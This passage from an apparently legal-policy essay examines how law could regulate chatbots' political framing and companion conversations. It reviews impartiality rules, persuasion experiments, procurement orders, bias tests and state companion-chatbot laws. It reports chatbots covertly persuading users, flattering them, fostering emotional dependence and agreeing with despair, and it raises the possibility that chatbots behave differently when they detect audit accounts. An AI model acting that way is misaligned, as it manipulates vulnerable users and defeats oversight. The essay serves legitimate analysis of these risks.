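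Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, define communication bias as the systematic favouring of certain social, cultural or political perspectives in a model's output. They stress that it can occur in claims that are neither false nor truthful, and the word "merger" is a good example. They conclude that EU law deals with such bias mostly as a by-product of rules against illegal content and unsafe systems. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, go further and describe it as problematic but still legal. OpenAI must now assess ChatGPT's risks to civic discourse, but that duty doesn't specify what a fair answer about the hospital would contain, as a framing duty would have to.

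### Due impartiality in Britain

British television and radio stations need a licence from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and must follow its rules on due impartiality. The rules cover all news, as well as other programmes that deal with political controversy or current public policy. Newspapers have no such duty, and neither do chatbots, which need no broadcasting licence.

"Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. Ofcom doesn't expect equal time for each side or a mention of every argument. A presenter can express strong opinions as long as other views get a proper hearing, which a station can sometimes provide over a series of linked programmes. On major political matters, the station must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight.

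Ofcom usually starts from a complaint. It obtains a recording of the programme and considers whether the subject falls under the rules, which views were included, how firmly the presenter challenged them, and what viewers expect from that channel. The broadcaster can respond before Ofcom publishes its decision. For serious or repeated breaches, Ofcom can fine the broadcaster or revoke its licence.

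In February 2024 the news channel GB News gave the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an hour to answer questions from an audience. Ofcom found a breach of its impartiality rules because the audience could not challenge his answers, the presenter rarely did, and the programme included too little of his opponents' views. Ofcom did not need to find that anything Sunak said was false. It later fined the channel £100,000, and GB News disputed the decision.

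Impartiality does not require stations to treat a false claim as one side of a debate. In 2018 Ofcom found against the BBC because a radio presenter did not challenge Lord Lawson, a former chancellor, when he wrongly said that global temperatures had fallen over the previous decade. A chatbot under the same rule could not balance the hospital's real survival figures with invented ones.

### The American fairness doctrine

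The United States once had a similar rule. From 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, required stations to cover controversial public issues and to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook free time to reply.

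The Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). Far more people wanted to broadcast than the frequencies could carry, so the government had to choose who got a licence. The Court reasoned that the government could therefore require licence holders to share the airwaves, and that the public's right to hear different views mattered more than the station's wishes.

Five years later the Court refused to apply the same idea to newspapers. The *Miami Herald* had printed editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for Florida's legislature, and a state law entitled him to a free reply of equal prominence. His lawyers argued that a few companies had come to control the press, so ordinary people could no longer answer back. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court acknowledged that argument but unanimously struck down the law, reasoning that editors should decide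 what to print and how to treat public issues. It also feared that editors would avoid controversy so they wouldn't have to print replies.

The FCC came to believe that its own doctrine had this effect on broadcasters, and that cable television and new stations had made the scarcity argument obsolete. In 1987 President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written the doctrine into statute, and the FCC abandoned the doctrine weeks later.

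In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the reasoning of *Tornillo* to the internet. Texas had barred large social networks from moderating posts by viewpoint, and Florida had restricted moderation in other ways. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere with that expression to achieve what it considers a better ideological balance. The majority did not decide whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

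These decisions would make it very hard to defend a US law requiring chatbots to frame political questions impartially. Chatbots do not depend on scarce broadcast frequencies, and under *Tornillo* the state could not justify the law by arguing that a few companies dominate the market. A company could present its written guidelines on political answers as editorial standards like those in *Moody*. The state's best reply would be that a chatbot's output is not speech, a question Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*.

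### Whether chatbots change political opinions

A duty governing how chatbots frame political questions restricts speech, so justifying it requires evidence that their framing has a real effect. Several large experiments from 2025 and 2026 address this.

Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked Americans to chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025) report that people exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, and that it moved opponents of its candidate more than it moved supporters. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and another on a Massachusetts vote about psychedelic drugs, where the effect was larger.

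In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with British participants. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for one side.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closest to testing ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for several weeks. For some users, they secretly instructed it to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued with them. In a separate test, participants had to discuss social media with the chatbot,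 which gave either a favourable or a balanced account.

The table gives the results. Velez and colleagues measured shifts in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary.

| Experiment | People compared | What the chatbot did | Average shift | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | More than 2,300 in the US | Argued for a candidate | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | About a third after a month |
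| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 in the UK | Argued for one side of an issue | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36% to 42% after a month, for one model |
| Velez and colleagues, open argument | 1,406 | Argued once about basic income | 0.36 standard deviations | Not tested |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden argument | 2,566 | Inserted arguments over eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations | Not tested |
| Velez and colleagues, slanted account | 2,922 | Described social media favourably instead of evenly | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |

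In a vote on basic income, the open argument would have shifted the result by about 21 percentage points and the hidden one by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The hidden arguments failed partly because many users never received one. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the users concerned never saw a mention of basic income. The estimated effect on users who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open argument. Users whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. One likely reason is that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

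Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. They cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026. This low share is a strong argument against the fear that a company could secretly change its users' political views by inserting politics into unrelated conversations.

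It is weaker against the hospital reply, because Martin raised the subject himself. The social media test is the closest match, since people discussed a subject and received either a slanted or a balanced account of it. The slant shifted their views about half as much as the open argument did on basic income, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. But the researchers paid people to have that conversation and told the chatbot to favour one side. An unintended slant might be milder.

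The experiments also suggest that a rule requiring accuracy would miss much of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly by supplying many checkable claims. The most persuasive instructions made models less accurate, but telling one model to make up information reduced its accuracy without making it more persuasive. Adapting arguments to the individual added less than one point. Most of the persuasion can therefore come from an accurate selection of facts, and a framing duty regulates that selection.

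Most of these participants knew they were in a study, and those in the voter experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this may put people on their guard. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a chatbot persuaded Americans less when they were warned that its training favoured the opposing party. Opinions may also lead to action, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI made people more likely to sign real British petitions.

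### How a small slant can spread

The experiments measure effects on individuals, whereas a framing duty is meant to protect public debate. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied how a slant might spread when people ask AI to polish their social media posts. They gave nine models posts and arguments on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. Every model still shifted opinions in a consistent direction on several topics, for example towards support for gun control.

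They then built a mathematical model of a social network. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At every step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they see in their friends' posts. The weight on the original opinion, λ, measures stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI edits every post and moves the opinion in it part of the way towards a point that the AI treats as neutral. If it keeps a share *m* of the writer's opinion, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from one round of editing multiplied by:

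(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

Suppose the average opinion on the hospital merger is 0.4, the AI's neutral point is 0.6, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way there (*m* = 0.9). One round of editing shifts the average by 0.02. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, and the final shift is almost 0.06. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. In simulations on real networks, with some users not using AI at all, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial effect.

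These results come from a model, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the effect on a real platform. Edited posts also reach other people directly, whereas Martin's hospital reply spreads only if he repeats it.

Their other finding bears more directly on regulation. X offers a button that asks its chatbot, Grok, to explain a post. Using X's published instructions, the researchers requested explanations of 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Most of Grok's claims about the anti-abortion posts supported the post's position, compared with 35% of its claims about the abortion-rights posts. The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time and traced most of the imbalance to a guideline to provide "based" insights that challenge "mainstream narratives". The posts dated from 2016 and concerned one topic, so the test does not establish a general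 slant in Grok, but it does show that an outsider can trace a slant to a particular sentence the company wrote. A regulator would need that kind of evidence.

### A framing duty imposed by purchase

The American government imposes something like a framing duty on the language models it buys, without regulating the chatbots the public uses. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires models bought by federal agencies to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's ban on manipulating responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

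The order bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A model with an openly disclosed slant might therefore comply, so this part of the order is closer to a disclosure rule than to British impartiality rules. The ban also would not cover a slant that emerged unintentionally from training.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must obtain basic documents about a model and a channel for reporting biased answers. For more sensitive uses, they can request the system prompts, content filters and results of bias tests. Contracts should let agencies terminate them if the company refuses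 to correct violations. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, then revised the wording. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* describes a March 2026 draft that required "commercial efforts" to comply with the neutrality principle, and a stricter June draft that required companies to ensure compliance. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause mostly drops the principles and the ban on partisan judgments, and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually.

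The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and the law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). The order itself still applies. On 20 October, a Pentagon official told the military's purchasing staff that compliance with the order was mandatory and gave them model contract language.

The GSA clause still gives officials a lot of power. They can run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor they choose, and can suspend the model at any time. Companies cannot know in advance what will count as ideological. The clause does not bind the chatbot that Martin uses, but a company that sells one model to both agencies and the public may find it cheaper to train it once, to suit the government's preferences. American law lets the government choose what it buys, but the Supreme Court held in 2013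 that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A company could rely on that decision if an agency demanded changes to its public chatbot.

### How companies test themselves

The budget office's guidance mentions tests with pairs of political prompts, which AI companies already use. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs. One prompt might ask for an essay defending a Republican health policy, and the other for one defending the Democratic policy. Another model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful and acknowledge opposing views, and whether the chatbot refuses one request but not the other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

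OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to emotionally charged. A model checks the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's anger, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias.

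That last figure is weak evidence about political answers, because it counts replies on every subject, including recipes and computer code. A company also chooses its own questions and decides what counts as a fault, and a model used as the judge may have the same slant the test is supposed to find. Both tests focus on American politics and short exchanges. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that most larger models lean slightly left on average, though a company can disagree about where the neutral point lies.

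The paired test also differs from due impartiality because it checks whether people on opposite sides get equal help. Martin's question about the hospital took no side, so there is no opposing question to pair it with. OpenAI's check for one-sided coverage fits it better, but the merger reply might pass because it mentions the longer journeys. A test could catch a slant that these checks miss by showing the same reply to readers with different politics and asking them which way it leans.

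### Whether the broadcaster's duty transfers

A regulator would have to sample a chatbot's answers, because there is no schedule to monitor or broadcast to replay. Suppose it asked the hospital question 400 times, from accounts with different histories. If 60% of the replies led with the case for the merger, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so the imbalance would be unlikely to be due to chance. Velez and colleagues expect that independent audits like this could reveal when a chatbot's answers become more political. Campaigners have already tried something similar. MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) reports that the Civil Liberties Union for Europe put structured prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini during Hungary's 2026 election and often received unreliable and inconsistent guidance.

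A company might recognise the test accounts and answer them more carefully, as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test, so auditors would also need anonymised samples of real replies. Even then, if half of the replies favoured the merger and half opposed it, the sample would look balanced although every reader had received a slanted answer. Ofcom can accept balance across a series of programmes because viewers can watch the whole series, but Martin sees only one reply. The test would have to examine how far individual replies lean, as well as the average.

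Each user also influences the reply. If Martin asks for the best arguments against the closure, he wants a one-sided answer, and a duty that prevented it would make the chatbot less useful. The American order's exception for judgments the user requests is sensible here. Flattery makes the boundary less clear. If Martin mentions that he distrusts the government and the chatbot adopts his suspicion, he has helped produce a slant he did not ask for. A reasonable rule would apply impartiality to questions asked neutrally and forbid the chatbot to infer a political preference the user never stated.

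Somebody must also decide what balance means. Ofcom has decades of published decisions on significant views and due weight, but it applies them to a limited number of programmes, after hearing from the broadcaster. A chatbot answers questions about every country's politics, and a position that is marginal in one country may be in government in another. Requiring chatbots to present every side of every question would produce long, bland replies, and companies might prefer to refuse political questions, as American stations avoided controversy. Regulators could limit these problems by applying the duty only during election campaigns and only to a published list of major issues, and by counting unjustified refusals as failures.

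The strongest objection to impartiality rules is that governments may abuse them. The journalist Fred Friendly documented how the Democratic Party encouraged fairness complaints against right-wing radio stations in the 1960s, hoping that the cost would make them drop hostile programmes. Trump's order names only one ideology as an example of dogma, and it is one his opponents hold. A later president could replace it with one of Trump's. In China, officials already decide which political answers are acceptable.

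Independent regulators and courts reduce this danger but do not remove it. Ofcom makes its decisions independently of ministers, and in 2025 the High Court overturned two of them after a challenge by GB News. A safer arrangement would separate the people who write the test questions from those who can impose fines, and would publish the questions, replies and scoring after each round. It could also prescribe no answers and only require companies to publish their chatbots' political instructions and let outsiders sample the replies. If a newspaper reported that a chatbot called the hospital plan a merger in nine replies out of ten, readers could judge the slant without an official deciding which word was correct.

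## Laws and proposals written for conversation itself

Since 2025, New York and California have directly regulated conversations like the ones Martin has each night about his wife. An impartiality rule would not address these conversations, and product law helps only after an injury. The state laws put duties on a chatbot's operator, the company that offers it to users, and courts don't first have to decide whether a reply is a publication or a product. Lawmakers were largely responding to the deaths behind the injury suits.

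### The first companion chatbot laws

New York's law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), has applied since November 2025. It covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". To count, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes software designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could therefore argue that the chatbot falls outside the law, however Martin uses it.

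California's law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and has a broader definition. It covers a chatbot that gives human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", whatever the company intended, so ChatGPT probably qualifies. The exceptions include customer service bots and video game characters that can discuss only the game.

New York requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. The opening notice is needed only once a day. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, but it also requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. These notices probably achieve little on their own. When Sewell Setzer was using Character.AI, it already displayed a notice that its characters'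 remarks were made up.

Both states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it must include a referral to a crisis service such as a hotline. California operators must also publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Neither law sets a standard for how reliably the software must detect a crisis. Neither regulates the conversation after the referral, so a chatbot could show Martin a hotline number and then go back to agreeing that his life is hopeless.

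Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The violation must have caused the injury, so users still face the causation problem in the suits against OpenAI.

### Two stricter laws for minors

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. In his veto message, reprinted by the California Legislature, he objected to rules that "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". On 10 September 2026 he signed a compromise named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the compromise.

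Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot sends no push notifications. It also doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next, although operators with effective safeguards can allow this for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.

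Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things to a child. These include simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks and flattering the child excessively. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. The statute lets operators choose the helpline, although Lecher reports that they must alert parents.

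Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Independent audits start by January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The timetable also seems to leave a gap, because the law deletes the 2025 duties towards known minors, apparently from January 2027, while most of the new ones begin in July.

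New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), was signed on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation. It prohibits 12 features for minors, such as suggesting that the chatbot has feelings, implying a personal or professional relationship, presenting personal opinions, and flattery. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. Operators must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator.

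Unlike California, New York doesn't generally excuse an operator that took reasonable measures. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*) that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

New York's new law forbids chatbots to use anything a minor revealed about their mental health in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours before. If a girl describes a suicide plan on Monday and returns on Wednesday saying she feels calm, the chatbot apparently may not use what she said on Monday. California's restriction on memory exempts information needed for the child's safety, and New York's attorney general could usefully interpret the New York law the same way.

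### Other states and Congress

Twelve states had some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse, and Hawaii's was the latest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is much stricter than Adam's Law because it would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age checks. It will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). But his December 2025 executive order told officials not to propose overriding state laws that protect children.

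### Britain and China

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search services, pornography, and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. A companion app could meet all three conditions. A chatbot with web retrieval may count as a search service, but it is uncertain how much that helps a user whose conversation involves no search.

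The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). It lets ministers make regulations on illegal AI-generated content. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects this power to bring many more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, with penalties of up to 10% of global revenue. The power puts no duty on a companion app until ministers use it. It also covers only illegal content, and encouraging a lonely man to rely on a chatbot is not a crime. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, but it requires intent, so regulations would have to settle whose intent counts when a model wrote the words.

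The House of Lords had also voted to make it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* predicted that the government would oppose the proposal, but Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes such an offence as part of the final Act. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the government changed its mind.

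China adopted its rules on human-like interactive AI on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover systems that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interactions, according to *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins says providers must file a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The rules also include specific protections for minors and elderly people.

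The draft that regulators published in December 2025 required a stronger crisis response than either American state has adopted. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human employee had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

### Four proposals

Scholars and commentators have suggested broader duties that would also protect adults. One proposal, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, would make companies liable for the relationships their chatbots simulate. Its appeal is that a court could address the months of apparent affection that harm someone like Martin without having to find one wrongful sentence or separate the chatbot's design from its words, as Judge Conway tried to do in *Garcia*.

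It is hard, though, to say when a relationship begins, especially with a general-purpose chatbot that becomes friendly gradually, reply by reply. Some users also value these relationships, and a jury would have to decide whether the chatbot deepened a user's loneliness or relieved it. American courts have been reluctant to judge such questions. During the twentieth century, most states abolished lawsuits over broken engagements and stolen affections, partly because the suits invited speculation and blackmail.

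In *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), Jane Bambauer starts from existing negligence law and considers whether a company's duty should resemble that of a search engine, a mass-media publisher or a professional adviser. A search engine has little responsibility for the pages it finds, and a publisher has no duty to check its books for readers, as the court held in the mushroom foragers' case. A professional such as a doctor owes a duty of care because they give individual advice to somebody who relies on it.

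The approach lets courts use familiar rules and adjust them to what the chatbot is doing. But one conversation can pass through all three roles within an hour. The professional analogy also assumes a standard that expert witnesses can describe, and there is no chatbot profession whose standard they could describe. If courts held chatbots to a therapist's standard, companies might respond by ending the conversation whenever someone sounded unhappy.

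Jack Balkin, whose idea of trustworthy intermediaries influenced Abiri, proposed in 2016 that companies holding personal data should be "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, must put the client's interests first. Balkin would give digital companies milder versions of the duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, because people depend on these companies and cannot see how they use the data. The proposal fits chatbots well, since Martin has told his chatbot more than he has told his doctor. Under these duties, the company could not use his grief to sell him things or keep him talking.

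Lina Khan and David Pozen replied to Balkin in 2019 that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company funded by advertising cannot easily be loyal to users whose attention it sells. Subscriptions reduce this conflict but don't remove it, since a dependent user is unlikely to cancel. The duties Balkin proposed also concern what companies do with information more than whether a reply is true or kind. He argued that the First Amendment allows more regulation within relationships that carry such duties, but in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

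Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2024) propose a legal duty to tell the truth. Their concern is careless speech, their term for plausible answers with factual errors, misleading references or missing context. Each error may be too small to sue over, but together they could damage science, education and public debate. They find that existing European duties of truthfulness are mostly limited to particular sectors and professions. They want companies to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes.

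Their proposal is the only one of the four that would directly help the builder, because it doesn't require him to have used the chatbot. It would also cover the ibuprofen answer. Its weak point is that someone has to decide what is true on contested questions, which is why they want a public process instead of leaving the choice to companies. It also does less for people in despair, because a chatbot can harm a suicidal person without saying anything false, for example by offering an opinion such as "Your children have let you down."

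### One evening, rule by rule

Suppose Martin opens a chatbot at 8 pm. In message 1, it greets him by asking whether he still feels as low as he did last night. At 9:15, in message 40, it tells him that it understands him better than his children do. By message 90, at 11 pm, they have been talking for three hours. In message 100 he writes that he sees little point in going on, and in message 115 that he will end his life tonight.

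The table assumes that the chatbot meets each law's definition. For the two laws that protect minors, it assumes that the user is 16.

| Rule | What it would require, and when | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | Notices that it isn't human at 1 and 90; a crisis referral at 100 | The detection protocol, and whether the notices and referral appeared |
| California's 2025 law | A crisis referral at 100 | The published protocol and the conversation record |
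| New York's 2026 law, user aged 16 | No use of last night's remark at 1; no claim of closeness at 40 | The replies and the age check |
| Adam's Law, user aged 16 | A stop after an hour, before 40 | The settings, the risk assessment and any saved messages |
| Liability for simulated relationships | No fixed message, but a pattern visible by 40 | The history of all their conversations |
| Bambauer's professional analogy | Reasonable care, probably from 100 | Expert evidence on what a careful adviser would do |
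| Balkin's duty of loyalty | No use of his grief to prolong the conversation, from 1 | The company's targets and training rewards |
| Duty to tell the truth | No false claim of understanding at 40 | The company's tests and corrections |

For an adult, the two laws in force do the least between messages 1 and 100, when the conversation is getting worse. They also require nothing new at message 115, although Martin has gone from despair to a plan by then. Adam's Law does distinguish despair from a plan, because a credible and imminent threat triggers the parent notice or the direct helpline connection. But a 16-year-old would reach the law's daily time limit before writing message 100, and it has no express exception that keeps the conversation open for a child in crisis. After the cutoff, she might go to bed, call a friend or be left alone with suicidal thoughts.

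New York's 2026 law could protect Martin by accident. An operator may provide the features prohibited for minors only after determining that the user is not a minor, so Martin should get the version meant for teenagers until the company checks his age.

The duties also differ in the evidence needed to prove a breach. A court can easily verify that a notice appeared or that a session ended after an hour. Claims about loyalty and reasonable care require internal documents and experts, so they are slower and more expensive. Adam's Law requires operators to keep a child's messages about self-harm for at least three years once they have notified a parent of an imminent threat, or know that the child died or engaged in serious self-harm because of the conversations. Connecting the child to a helpline does not by itself trigger this duty. The two 2025 laws contain no such duty, so an adult's family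 may find that the company has deleted the record.

### A duty that grows with the conversation

Fixed triggers are easy to enforce but don't suit a conversation that gradually becomes dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A better rule would increase a company's duty as signs of danger accumulate.

The first steps would have to be mild because detection software makes mistakes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For every 100,000 users, a filter that caught 90% of those at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people at risk and about 1,000 who are not, so only about 12% of its alerts would be correct.

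Showing a hotline number to 1,000 people who don't need it does little harm, so a law could require it at the first sign. Telling their families or sending police would be very intrusive and could teach people to hide their feelings. Those measures should wait for stronger evidence, such as a stated plan or several signs over many messages. For evidence in between, the company could have the chatbot stop agreeing with expressions of hopelessness, encourage the user to contact a particular friend, or offer a conversation with a trained person.

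In Martin's case, the chatbot would have stopped presenting itself as closer to him than his children were at message 40, given him a hotline number at message 100 and offered to connect him to a human at message 115. A court could check each step against the record and the company's own written thresholds. Those thresholds would need outside review, since a company that set them too high would otherwise comply by doing nothing. The monitoring would also reduce users' privacy, because software would have to look for signs of distress in conversations they consider private.

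### Young people and lawful information

Civil-liberties groups and the technology industry object that rules for minors cut young people off from information they have a right to receive. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a case about video games, the Supreme Court held that states have no free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed. In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, written for an industry association, Sepe (2026) argued that New York's definitions were vague and would discourage useful AI for young people. He wanted the law to protect only children under 13.

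The concern is strongest where a rule depends on the subject of the conversation. New York's law bans replies that "facilitate" sexually explicit conduct or unlawful drug use, with no express exception for health advice. A company facing $25,000 per violation may not answer a 17-year-old who asks about contraception or how to help a friend who has overdosed. Parental controls raise a similar problem for a gay teenager whose parents are hostile. California's law excuses the operator from notifying a parent if that would risk serious harm to the child, but the child still can't lift the time limits without a parent's help.

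Supporters reply that the laws mostly regulate how a chatbot behaves, not which subjects it can discuss. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the target as features that simulate companionship through personification and emotional engagement. A teenager can still learn about contraception from books, search engines or a chatbot that doesn't pretend to be her boyfriend. California also states that its list of prohibited behaviour doesn't stop chatbots from giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

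The reply is convincing for fake affection, push notifications and sexual role-play, but less so for New York's ban on facilitating certain conduct. It also doesn't remove the incentive to ban minors altogether. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, before either of the stricter laws existed, and under Adam's Law an operator that bars children avoids most of the duties. Legislators could reduce that incentive by protecting operators that give minors accurate health and crisis information in good faith, and by letting older teenagers get that information after they reach the two-hour limit.
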